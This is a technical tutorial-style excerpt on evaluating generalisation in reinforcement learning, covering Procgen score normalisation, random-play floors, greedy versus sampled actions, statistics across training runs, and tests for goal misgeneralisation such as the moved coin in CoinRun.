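| CoinRun | 5 | 5.7 | 10 | 0.14 |
| BossFight | 0.5 | 1.4 | 13 | 0.07 |
| BigFish | 1 | 2.8 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Dodgeball | 1.5 | 1.1 | 19 | −0.02 |
| Heist | 3.5 | 2.9 | 10 | −0.10 |

The rescaled scores average 0.19, almost the same as the competition baseline's 0.20 with the same number of levels and steps. The two averages cover different games, so they are only roughly comparable. Both are far below the 0.61 that the competition winner reached with the same small number of levels and steps, so these results show the limits of a basic method rather than the best that agents can do.

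Longer training would probably raise many of these scores, though in Heist it helped only on the training levels. The near-perfect scores for StarPilot and FruitBot come from PPO agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained for eight billion steps, 1,000 times as long as the agents in the table.

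## Scoring the test

After the test episodes, the evaluator has thousands of returns from several trained agents on both training and test levels. Some common ways of summarising these returns can make an agent that has learned nothing look like one that generalises well.

### Test return first, generalisation gap second

The generalisation gap is training return minus test return, so an agent that acts at random has a gap near zero. A badly trained agent can therefore win a comparison of gaps. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, compared several methods on 200 easy training levels of each Procgen game. Three of their results for Miner, where a robot digs for diamonds and then heads for the exit, were:

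| Method | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 11.3 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| IDAAC | 11.5 | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| LEEP | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

LEEP trains several policies on overlapping subsets of the training levels and rewards them for agreeing with each other. It did better than PPO on new levels of Maze and Heist. In Miner it hardly learned to play, and it had the smallest gap between training and test scores but by far the lowest scores.

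Kirk and colleagues recommend judging agents by their test return first. The gap between training and test returns can then help separate agents with very similar test returns. The gap also matters to someone who would accept a lower average score for more confidence that an agent will do as well after training as during it.

The gap can mislead even when it is used only to break ties. In Heist, IDAAC and another method, UCB-DrAC, both scored 3.5 on new levels. An agent can score that without seeing the screen, so neither method had shown any useful skill on new levels, and IDAAC's smaller gap (1.0, against 2.7 for UCB-DrAC) was not a reason to prefer it.

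The training and test returns must also be measured by the same procedure. For Prioritized Level Replay in StarPilot, Zisselman and colleagues report 2.6 on training levels and 27.9 on new ones, a gap of −25.3. Both sets of levels come from the same generator, so the new ones can't be that much easier. Zisselman and colleagues took scores for competing methods from the original papers, so these two numbers probably come from different procedures or scales.

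### Putting games on one scale

The maximum return is 10 in Heist and about 64 in StarPilot, so a gain of two points is large in Heist but small in StarPilot. Cobbe and colleagues therefore normalise returns as $(R - R_{min})/(R_{max} - R_{min})$ before averaging them, a formula the 2020 competition later adopted.

$R_{min}$ is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen, which can still pick up habits such as always running right in CoinRun. For 11 of the 16 games, $R_{max}$ follows directly from the rules. For CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, it is the average of the highest possible scores on many generated levels. For StarPilot and FruitBot, which have no obvious practical maximum, it is the score of the PPO agents trained for eight billion steps.

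On easy levels of Miner, $R_{min}$ is 1.5 and $R_{max}$ is 13. An agent that averages 5.93 on new levels has a normalised return of

$$\frac{5.93 - 1.5}{13 - 1.5} = 0.39$$

If the same agent averages 7.48 on its training levels, its normalised training return is 0.52. Its normalised gap is 0.13, which is the raw gap of 1.55 points divided by 11.5, the difference between the two constants. The constants depend on the difficulty setting. $R_{max}$ is 20 on hard levels, and mistakenly using that value here would give a normalised test return of 0.24 instead of 0.39.

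Some papers instead divide each score by PPO's score in the same game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) advises against this because a few games then dominate the average. For example, in the scores that Zisselman and colleagues list, IDAAC gets 18.5 on new levels of BigFish and PPO gets 2.9, a ratio of 6.4. The ratio averages 1.74 over all 16 games, and BigFish alone accounts for 45% of that improvement over PPO. Normalising the scores with the constants of Cobbe and colleagues reduces BigFish's share to 13%.

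### Measuring a random floor

An agent that picks actions uniformly at random usually scores below $R_{min}$, so a normalised return of 0 doesn't represent random play. The random agent's score also depends on which levels it gets. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) argues that every evaluator should measure this score directly, on the same levels and with the same code as the trained agent.

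For each of its eight games, the study trained six PPO policies for 8 million steps, three with each of two network designs. Each policy played 384 episodes on training levels and 384 on new ones, first drawing its actions from the policy's probabilities (sampled) and then always taking the most probable action (greedy). The scores on new levels were:

| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy | Is sampled play clearly above the floor? |
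|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | yes |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | yes |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | yes |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | yes |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | yes |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | uncertain |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | uncertain |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | no |

The last column is based on a significance test with Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study tests several games at once. In BigFish and BossFight, all six policies scored above the floor, but scores differed so much between the two network designs that six runs weren't enough to rule out chance.

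Measuring the floor on both sets of levels also corrects for one set being easier than the other. Let $F_{train}$ and $F_{test}$ be the returns of random play on the two sets. The gap above the floor is then

$$(J_{train} - F_{train}) - (J_{test} - F_{test})$$

In Heist, random play scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the new ones, an ordinary gap of 0.39. Its gap above the floor is zero by definition, because the floor is random play's own score on each set of levels.

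Beating random play is a weak test. In Dodgeball, the trained policies scored more than twice as much as random play, but their score of 1.09 was still below the 1.5 that an agent can reach without seeing the screen. An evaluator should add a stronger reference wherever one is easy to compute, such as the best single action, which was hard to beat in Freeway.

### Sampled and greedy actions

In Miner, the same six trained policies scored about five times as much as random play when they sampled their actions, but only about half as much as random play when they chose actions greedily. All six beat random play when sampling and scored below it when greedy. Testing them only with greedy actions would therefore suggest that they played worse than chance.

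Greedy and sampled action selection give nearly the same behaviour when a policy puts almost all its probability on one action, but they differ when it spreads its probability widely. Suppose that in some position a policy gives "left" a probability of 0.30, "right" 0.28, and divides the rest among other actions. A greedy agent always goes left. If left leads into a wall, the image on the screen doesn't change, so a greedy agent without memory keeps going left until time runs out. An agent that samples its actions soon tries something else.

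*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this problem with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and keeps guessing what it is until it guesses correctly, losing a point for each wrong guess. On the training pictures, the best policy is to always give the right answer. When DQN guessed wrong on a new picture, it repeated the same guess at every step.

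The best policy for an agent without memory can be worked out exactly. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that $y$ is the right answer, given what the agent learned in training, and let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the agent guesses $y$. If the right answer is $y$, the agent needs $1/\pi(y)$ guesses on average, so its overall average is

$$\sum_y \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The average number of guesses is smallest when $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p(y)}$. Suppose a picture shows a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2. The agent should then guess "shirt" two thirds of the time and "coat" one third, which takes 1.8 guesses on average. A greedy agent would always guess "shirt", so it would never finish the fifth of its episodes in which the picture shows a coat. An agent that remembered its last guess could rule out "shirt" after one failure and finish in 1.2 guesses on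 average.

Random actions don't always help, though. Greedy play scored higher than sampled play in FruitBot and BossFight, perhaps because a single stray move can do serious harm when there are obstacles or bullets to avoid. So no fixed correction can convert scores from one rule into scores from the other.

Procgen's duplicate actions are probably not the main cause of the poor greedy scores. In Miner, three of the 15 actions move left and three move right, so a policy could favour left overall but split that probability three ways, leaving a different action as the most probable one. When the study added up the probabilities of equivalent actions and chose the most probable group, the scores in Miner and Heist stayed below the floor, at 0.47 and 0.08. This check isn't conclusive, because the study identified equivalent actions during random play, and some of them may differ in situations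 that only a trained agent reaches.

Duplicate actions affect a policy's entropy, a common diagnostic that is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. Researchers may take high entropy as a sign that training has failed. In Miner, the policies played well above chance even though their entropy was 77% of the maximum. About two thirds of that entropy came from splitting probability between actions with identical effects.

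Sampling actions tests the policy that PPO trained, so it is the natural first choice for PPO. For DQN, which learns the value of each action, the natural choice is to take the action with the highest value. If a robot running a PPO policy will always take the policy's most probable action, its operator might want to know how the policy performs that way. The evaluator then only has to report that choice and use the same rule on training and test levels.

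### A large gap with no measurable transfer

In Heist, it would be wrong to read a large gap as partial success, with the agent carrying over only some of what it learned.

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* trained further agents on Heist for 25 million steps. With sampled actions, the results were:

| Heist | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
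| PPO, 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
| Random play | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |

Since a level of Heist pays 10 points or nothing, these scores mean that after the longer training the agents completed 69% of their training levels but only 30% of new ones, while random play completed 32%. The gap more than doubled because the agents got better at the training levels, while their play on new levels stayed at about the level of chance. (The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so training length may not be the only cause.)

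This doesn't rule out transfer. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the agents and random play runs from −0.73 to +0.44 points, so the agents might complete up to about 4% more of the new levels than random play. They might also have learned something useful, such as recognising keys, that didn't help them finish levels.

A statistically significant difference between two gaps can still mean little. One of the two network designs had a gap of 4.47 and the other 3.41 (p < 0.001). On new levels, the first scored about 2.7 and the second about 3.3. Random play scored 3.15, so neither had clearly learned anything that worked outside its training levels.

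Zisselman and colleagues found the same pattern in ten separate runs of PPO, which scored 6.1 on Heist's training levels and 2.4 on new ones. Their own method, ExpGen, also learned from 200 levels but scored 7.4 on new ones by changing how the agent acts during the test. ExpGen trains ten networks to earn reward and another to visit as many different situations as it can. If enough of the ten choose the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the exploring network takes over for a random number of steps, which often brings the agent to a place where the others agree again.

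ExpGen worked because the exploring network generalised much better than networks trained for reward. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that pursuing the reward in a training level leads a network along one route, which is easy to memorise, whereas exploring requires varied behaviour. But ExpGen needs eleven networks, and in games like BigFish and Plunder it was far behind the best methods unless combined with IDAAC.

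### What evaluation code does by default

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* also examined the published code of 12 Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025 to see how actions were chosen during testing. Eleven tested agents on new levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their PPO-style agents.

Only two papers explicitly chose between sampling actions and playing greedily. UCB-DrAC's code switches off greedy play in the line that runs the test, and *Impoola* has a setting that makes PPO sample and DQN act greedily. Three others sampled because a function did so by default. The remaining six took their test scores from code that also ran the training, which always samples. A researcher who copied the agent into a new test script could easily switch to greedy play without noticing, and in a game like Miner that would change the result completely.

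Those six projects also tested their agents on the new levels during training and reported a running average of scores from recent episodes. The agent's network kept changing during those episodes, so the average mixes results from several versions of the policy. The training score was calculated the same way, so comparing the two was still fair.

The audit covers code, and some of the papers may have used other scripts for their published results. It doesn't show that any published score is wrong.

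The experiments are limited to one training method and eight of Procgen's 16 games, all on easy levels, mostly with short training and three runs per network design. They also left out the reward scaling that PPO normally uses on Procgen, which probably made the agents weaker. Training usually makes a policy's choice of actions less random, so greedy and sampled scores may differ less for stronger agents. In Heist, however, greedy play still scored only 0.92 after 25 million steps, far below the floor.

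### Training runs and episodes

Two agents trained with the same method on the same levels can learn very different policies, because their networks start with different random weights and their early actions lead them to different experience. A single agent's score is therefore weak evidence about the training method.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) show in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that results from a few runs can be misleading. They trained DQN many times on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, and about 5% of the runs failed badly. The chance that ten runs include no failure is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Most researchers who tried ten runs would therefore overestimate DQN's average score and think it more reliable than it is. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and say that even 30 can be too few if failures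 are rare but severe.

More episodes can't replace more runs. Suppose an evaluator trains $n$ agents and tests each for $m$ episodes. Let $\sigma_{run}$ be the standard deviation of the agents' true average returns, and $\sigma_{ep}$ the standard deviation of a single agent's return from one episode to the next. If each episode uses a fresh random level, the standard error of the overall average is

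$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{run}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{ep}^2}{nm}}$$

In a game like Heist, where an agent scores 10 points on about 30% of levels and nothing on the rest, $\sigma_{ep}$ is about 4.6. If $\sigma_{run}$ is 0.5, the standard errors are:

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.21 |

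With three runs, the standard error can never fall below 0.29, however many episodes the agents play. Ten runs do better with a third of the episodes. (If all the agents play the same small set of test levels, the choice of levels adds a further error that extra runs can't remove.)

Retesting an agent makes its score more precise but doesn't add a training run. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* tested six policies per game on three draws of levels each. Counting these as 18 independent results would have made the standard error too small by a factor of up to $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. The study instead averaged each policy's three scores, which left six numbers per game to analyse.

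Using the same random seeds in every experiment doesn't solve the problem either. Agarwal and colleagues point out that some seeds may happen to suit one method better than another, and that readers want to know how a method would do with different seeds.

The usual 95% confidence interval for an average over $n$ runs is the average plus or minus $t \times s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation across runs. The multiplier $t$ is larger with few runs because $s$ is then more uncertain. It is 4.30 for three runs, 2.26 for ten and 1.96 for a very large number. Suppose an agent's average score is 6 and $s$ is 1. With three runs the interval is 3.5 to 8.5, and with ten it is 5.3 to 6.7. This formula assumes the scores roughly follow a bell curve, which isn't true if a few runs fail completely.

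### Averaging over runs and games

Agarwal and colleagues looked for summary statistics that work with few runs, because researchers often can't do many. They ran five methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then checked what other researchers would have concluded from only a few of those runs. The usual statistic, the median score across games, varied so much that reliable comparisons would have needed 50 to 100 runs, whereas published papers had mostly used three or five.

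"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean. An evaluator discards the lowest and highest quarters of the normalised scores from all runs and games, then averages the rest. A few extreme scores then have little influence, but half of the scores still count. By contrast, the median can stay the same even if an agent scores zero in nearly half the games.

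Suppose an agent has these normalised scores from three runs on each of four games:

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The ordinary mean is 0.42. The interquartile mean drops the three lowest scores (0.05, 0.10 and 0.12) and the three highest (all of game D), and averages the other six to get 0.36.

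A bootstrap interval shows how much this result depends on the particular runs:

1. For each game, draw three scores at random from its three runs, putting each score back before the next draw. Game C might give 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of the 12 scores drawn.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The range of the rest is the 95% interval.

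The interval for these scores is 0.24 to 0.43. It is wide partly because the failed run in game C can appear up to three times in a draw or not at all. Agarwal and colleagues call the method stratified because it draws separately within each game, which keeps the games equally represented. In their Atari experiments, the method worked well with ten runs per game but gave intervals that were too narrow with three. The real uncertainty in this example is therefore probably larger.

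The interquartile mean can also hide failures. If the failed run in game C had scored −0.50 instead of 0.05, the ordinary mean would have dropped to 0.38, but the interquartile mean would still be 0.36. Patterson and colleagues saw DQN agents fail completely in nearly every small task they tried, and some learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode. Patterson and colleagues consider the interquartile mean most useful across a collection of games, where a few very easy or very hard ones could otherwise dominate. For a single game, discarding the worst quarter of the runs could remove the failures a user needs to know about.

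Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another on a randomly chosen game. When they re-analysed published Procgen results with ten runs per game, several methods that their papers had presented as improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the earlier method. UCB-DrAC had a 40–50% chance of beating Prioritized Level Replay. This measure does not reflect the size of the difference, so it is best reported alongside average scores.

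### Reporting checklist

- **Policy:** Test a saved copy of the agent from a point in training chosen in advance. Say whether it sampled its actions or took the most probable one, and use the same rule on training and test levels.
- **Levels:** Give the training and test seeds, the difficulty and the number of different levels. Fix the random seed that selects the test levels, so that every agent plays the same ones.
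- **Returns:** Report training and test return for each game in the game's own points, followed by the gap.
- **References:** Measure random play on both sets of levels with the same code. Add a stronger reference if possible, such as the best single action or an agent trained without seeing the screen.
- **Normalisation:** Name the constants and check that they match the difficulty setting.
- **Runs:** Give the number of separate training runs and the number of episodes per run. Publish the score of every run, so that readers can see failures and calculate other summaries.
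- **Uncertainty:** Give a 95% interval based on training runs, and say how you calculated it. An unexplained "±" could be a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval.
- **Analysis:** Choose the statistical tests before looking at the results, and correct for the number of games. In the eight-game study, a less strict test would have classified BigFish and BossFight as clearly above the floor.
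- **Tuning:** Say which levels and runs you used to choose the method's settings. Train new agents with the chosen settings for the final score.

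## Checking whether a high score reflects the intended skill

An agent can score well above random play on thousands of new levels, in every training run, without having learned the skill its designers intended. Testing on new levels can reveal that an agent has memorised its training levels, but not that it relies on a shortcut that works on every level the generator makes.

### Habits that new levels cannot expose

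In CoinRun, the character always starts on the far left and the coin is always on the far right, as *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes. An agent could learn either to go to the coin or to go right and avoid obstacles.

Call the first policy $g$ and the second $h$, and let $J(\pi, c)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $c$. Going right always leads to the coin, so $J(g,c) = J(h,c)$ on every level. If $p_{test}(c)$ is the probability that a test episode uses level $c$, the difference between their test scores is

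$$J_{test}(g) - J_{test}(h) = \sum_c p_{test}(c)\,\big[J(g,c) - J(h,c)\big] = 0$$

Every term in the sum is zero, so adding levels changes nothing. The two policies also have the same training score and the same generalisation gap. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs a level that CoinRun's generator can't produce, with the coin somewhere else. (The agents that followed the opponent's paddle in Pong had a similar habit, which only an edited game revealed.)

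### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran this test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 hard levels of ordinary CoinRun, far more than agents had needed to close the generalisation gap in that game. They then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

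Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent still acts competently in new conditions but appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. They contrast this with capability failures, where the agent dies or gets stuck. "Goal" here describes a pattern of behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent has intentions.

To separate the two failures formally, they compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through a level. Either an agent maximising some reward function $R$ produced it, or a "device" did, meaning a simple fixed rule $d$ that links observations to actions:

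$$p_{agt}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{agt}(R), \qquad p_{dev}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{dev}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{dev}(d)$$

The term $\eta_{agt}$ is the prior probability of each reward function, and $\eta_{dev}$ is the prior probability of each rule. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if its return in the new conditions is low and $p_{agt}$ is higher on average than $p_{dev}$. Langosco and colleagues checked this definition on scripted paths through a 20×20 grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The calculation is impractical in larger environments, so Langosco and colleagues had to judge goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun from how the agents played.

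A success rate alone can hide the problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, testing their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them, but a baseline that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.5%, because the coin is often on the way. With so many levels, the difference of 3.6 percentage points is too large to be due to chance in which levels were chosen. But Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent was just better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one episode they show, the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lies in view behind it.

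A stricter baseline would be equally good at avoiding obstacles. Langosco and colleagues came closer to this by estimating how often an agent would touch the coin's position if the coin were invisible. Their own agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than that, so the coin may still have had a weak pull. (The two studies scored the test differently, so their rates aren't comparable.)

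### Working out what the agent learned instead

Running to the end of the level is consistent with at least two habits, "move right" and "go to the wall at the end". Langosco and colleagues tested which one the agent had learned by making the end wall passable. An agent drawn to the wall should have stopped there or turned back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

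PPO also trains a critic, a part of the network that predicts the return from each position and helps to train the policy. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and across 950 images, the presence of a visible coin made no measurable difference to its predictions. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different things from the same training. Looking only at the critic would have led a researcher to predict the wrong behaviour at the passable wall.

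Agents formed habits in other ways in two variants of Procgen's Maze. In the first, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In the second, the training target was a yellow line in a random place. When the test maze contained a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, following colour more than shape.

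A third game rewarded the agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

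### The effect of a few different training levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past a moved coin, and doing it in more levels reduced this further.

A simple calculation shows how small the difference in reward was. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, and $b$ the share of those in which an agent that just runs right hits the coin by accident. The coin is worth 10 points. If both policies otherwise complete every level, going for the coin earns more than running right by

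$$10\,\varepsilon(1-b)$$

points per episode. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $b = 0.55$, roughly the rate that Armstrong and colleagues measured for their baseline, the advantage is 0.09 points out of 10. That was apparently enough, probably because going for the coin costs nothing in the other 98% of levels.

The random positions don't have to cover the whole level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also find it elsewhere. But in Maze, when Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

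Once training includes moved coins, the evaluator needs a different change for the test, such as putting the coin in a type of location where it never appeared during training.

### A fault in the agent or an ambiguity in its training

As in Pong, the training rewards did not rule out the habit. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned full reward on all 100,000 levels, so no training method could have identified the intended goal from the rewards alone. Langosco and colleagues describe the mapping from states to reward in CoinRun and Maze as underspecified, and say that misgeneralisation is then unavoidable unless the training method happens to favour the intended behaviour.

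The yellow line is a clearer example than the coin, because nobody can tell whether a yellow gem or a red line is the right target without asking the designers. People might find the coin a more obvious target, but only because they know from other games that coins are worth collecting.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy also suggests that missing information caused the problem. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward and produced two possible reward functions, one for each interpretation. A person could then choose the right one from two pictures. After another 100,000 training steps on such levels with the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of test levels. An agent that pursued both possibilities, without the person's choice, reached 65.4%. Neither result is zero-shot, because both agents had trained on the altered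 levels.

Ambiguity is only part of the explanation. When the cheese appeared anywhere in a region around the corner during training, going to the corner itself often failed, so the rewards contained evidence against the habit. The agents still partly relied on it, which is a weakness of the training method.

The evaluator can tell these cases apart by checking whether the habit would have earned full reward in training. If it would have, the test has revealed a gap in the training levels, and the natural remedy is to add different levels. If the habit already lost the agent points in training, a better method or longer training might also help.

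The distinction matters less to someone who wants to use the policy. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent with the wrong goal could do more harm than an incompetent one, because it can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes.

### Why a seed does not reveal the cause

The coin test worked because Langosco and colleagues could move the coin without changing the rest of the game. Researchers can't do this with a benchmark that only lets them choose the seed. A new seed in Procgen changes the layout, artwork and enemies together, so when an agent fails on a new level, researchers can't tell from the score which change caused the failure.

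Kirk and colleagues say that benchmarks relying purely on procedural generation measure a "general" form of generalisation. Their main criticism is that researchers can't use these benchmarks to study a particular weakness without a lot of extra work. Researchers can label the generated levels, for example by counting the enemies in each, and compare the scores. But if longer levels tend to have more enemies, the comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of enemy count. Setting the number of enemies directly avoids this, but usually means rewriting the generator.

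Seeds also make it hard to test new combinations of familiar elements. An agent may have encountered both ice and a certain monster in training, but the researcher can't easily confirm that it never encountered them together.

Kirk and colleagues recommend combining procedural generation with controlled variation. The generator varies the levels, usually their layout, while the researcher sets the factors under study. If those factors stay constant in training and only one changes in the test, the researcher can attribute a difference in score to that factor.

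### Changing one part of the picture

Cherepanov and colleagues apply this idea to the game's appearance. Their platform game has 93 adjustable parameters. KAGE-Bench has 34 pairs of training and test settings, and the settings in each pair differ in only one of the parameters that affect the picture. The agent sees a single 128×128-pixel image and can move left, move right and jump. It receives reward for reaching new ground and small penalties for jumping, standing still and taking time. An episode counts as a success if the character travels 490 units, nearly the full distance of an ideal run.

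For each pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten PPO agents for 25 million steps and regularly tested them in both settings, with 128 episodes per test. The table shows the average success rates:

| What changes | Pairs | Success in the training setting | Success in the test setting | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The character's appearance | 5 | 76% | 60% | 21% |
| Distracting objects | 6 | 81% | 56% | 31% |
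| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% | 53% |
| Colour of the level itself | 1 | 86% | 32% | 63% |
| Lighting | 3 | 82% | 16% | 81% |
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 9 | 83% | 11% | 87% |

The averages hide large differences within each group. Adding 27 kinds of other characters had no effect on success, but adding seven shapes that looked like the agent's own character cut it by 92%. The agent had probably identified its character by shape and colour, which is a reasonable method when nothing else looks the same.

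Agents trained only on a black background lost 99% of their success rate when tested on purple, lime and indigo ones. Agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 19% on the same three colours. As with the moved coin, some variety in training helped, here by making the agents less sensitive to the background.

Measuring distance instead of success would make the failures look much milder. With image filters, agents almost never finished, but they still covered 88% of their usual distance on average.

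Cherepanov and colleagues also tested a fixed policy that always moves right and jumps, whatever is on the screen. It succeeded in 59% of episodes, more than the trained agents managed in the test settings of five of the six groups. Many of these agents would therefore have succeeded more often by ignoring the screen and following the fixed policy. The fixed policy doesn't play well overall, though, because its return was about −5,000, far worse than the trained agents' returns of −300 to −950.

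Two choices limit what we can conclude from the percentages. For each run, Cherepanov and colleagues recorded the highest score at any point in training, separately for the two settings. They did this to find out whether good transfer was possible, but it makes the test scores optimistic. They also selected the 34 pairs after a trial with the same PPO method, so that the set would include both severe and mild failures. The results therefore identify some changes that make this agent fail, but they don't show how often lighting or filters would make agents fail in general, and the ranking could be different for another method.

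### Setting the physics or the goal

Researchers can isolate physical factors in the same way. CARL is a collection of control tasks in which they can set properties such as gravity, mass, length and friction. Budhraja, Gangrade and colleagues (2026), in *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL*, chose it because the variation in seed-based benchmarks is hard to control. Their agents estimate the hidden property from the last few observations and actions, then act on that estimate. The score compares each agent with a policy that knows the true value, and takes the worst result over the test contexts:

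$$\max_c \frac{J^*(c) - J(\pi, c)}{|J^*(c)|}$$

Here $J^*(c)$ is the return of the informed policy, so a lower score is better. In a game about landing a spacecraft, they varied the sideways and downward pull of gravity separately and then together. They compared a large network without memory to an LSTM, a small network that can remember earlier steps:

| What varies | Large network without memory | LSTM |
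|---|---|---|
| Downward gravity | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Sideways gravity | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| Both | 1.40 | 0.56 |

A benchmark that changed both at once would provide only the last row. That row shows that the large network has a problem, and the rows above show that it comes from sideways gravity. The LSTM's apparent disadvantage with downward gravity is less certain, because its five runs varied a lot (standard deviation 0.29).

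MiniHack's level descriptions allow similar control, and Samvelyan also describes a separate tool for defining what earns reward. A version of the coin test would keep the staircase in one corner during training and vary its position in the test, while the generator varied the walls and monsters in both.

### Changing the generator

When the evaluator doesn't know which habit to look for, testing the agent on levels made by a different generator or a person may reveal one. These levels are unlikely to share all the regularities of those from the original generator.

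*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* tested this in four games. Agents trained on generated levels, either at a fixed high difficulty or with a difficulty that rose after each win and fell after each loss. They then played new generated levels and five levels made by people. The table gives the better training method for each game, with scores as a percentage of the maximum:

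| Game | Difficulty in training | New hard generated levels | Five human-made levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | fixed | 63% | 45–76% |
| Zelda | adjusted | 66% | 11–47% |
| Boulderdash | fixed | 28% | 10–20% |
| Frogs | adjusted | 57% | 0% |

In Solarfox, the agent did about as well on the human-made levels, though this result comes from a single training run. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, agents won 57% of the hard generated levels and none of the human-made ones.

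To find an explanation, the researchers generated 1,000 levels of each game and mapped them by similarity, but similarity was a poor guide to whether an agent would succeed. One human-made Frogs level has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four were close to a small group of generated levels, but the agents failed on those four too. In Boulderdash, all five human-made levels were very different from the generated ones, yet agents still scored some points.

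Human-made levels may also be harder. In Zelda, agents trained directly on four of them scored 82–90% of the maximum on those levels, partly by memorising them, so the levels were at least learnable. The paper has no such comparison for Frogs, so the cause of the zero score there is less certain.

*Beyond Specialization* (2026) provides a fuller comparison with a simulated robot that finds its way using a laser scanner. Each policy trained for 100 million steps on one generator or on a mixture of all four. The table shows the percentage of maps on which the robot reached its goal, averaged over three training runs:

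| Trained on | Scattered obstacles | Mazes | Irregular corridors | Tile-based maps | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Mazes | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Irregular corridors | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Tile-based maps | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The policy trained among scattered obstacles scored almost perfectly on new maps of the same kind. In mazes it drove straight towards the goal and hit a wall 96.7% of the time. Part of its reward came from reducing the straight-line distance to the goal. Driving straight at the goal works well in open spaces, so testing on any number of new open maps would not have exposed the habit.

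Mazes are harder for every policy, but this explains only part of the drop from 99.5% to 3.3%. The policy trained on mazes reached 75.1% on them, so about 24 of the 96.2 points lost come from the harder maps and about 72 from failed transfer.

The maze policy, by contrast, sometimes overshot the goal in open spaces and circled it until time ran out, because it had learned to move at a speed that suited corridors. Counting collisions and timeouts separately revealed both habits.

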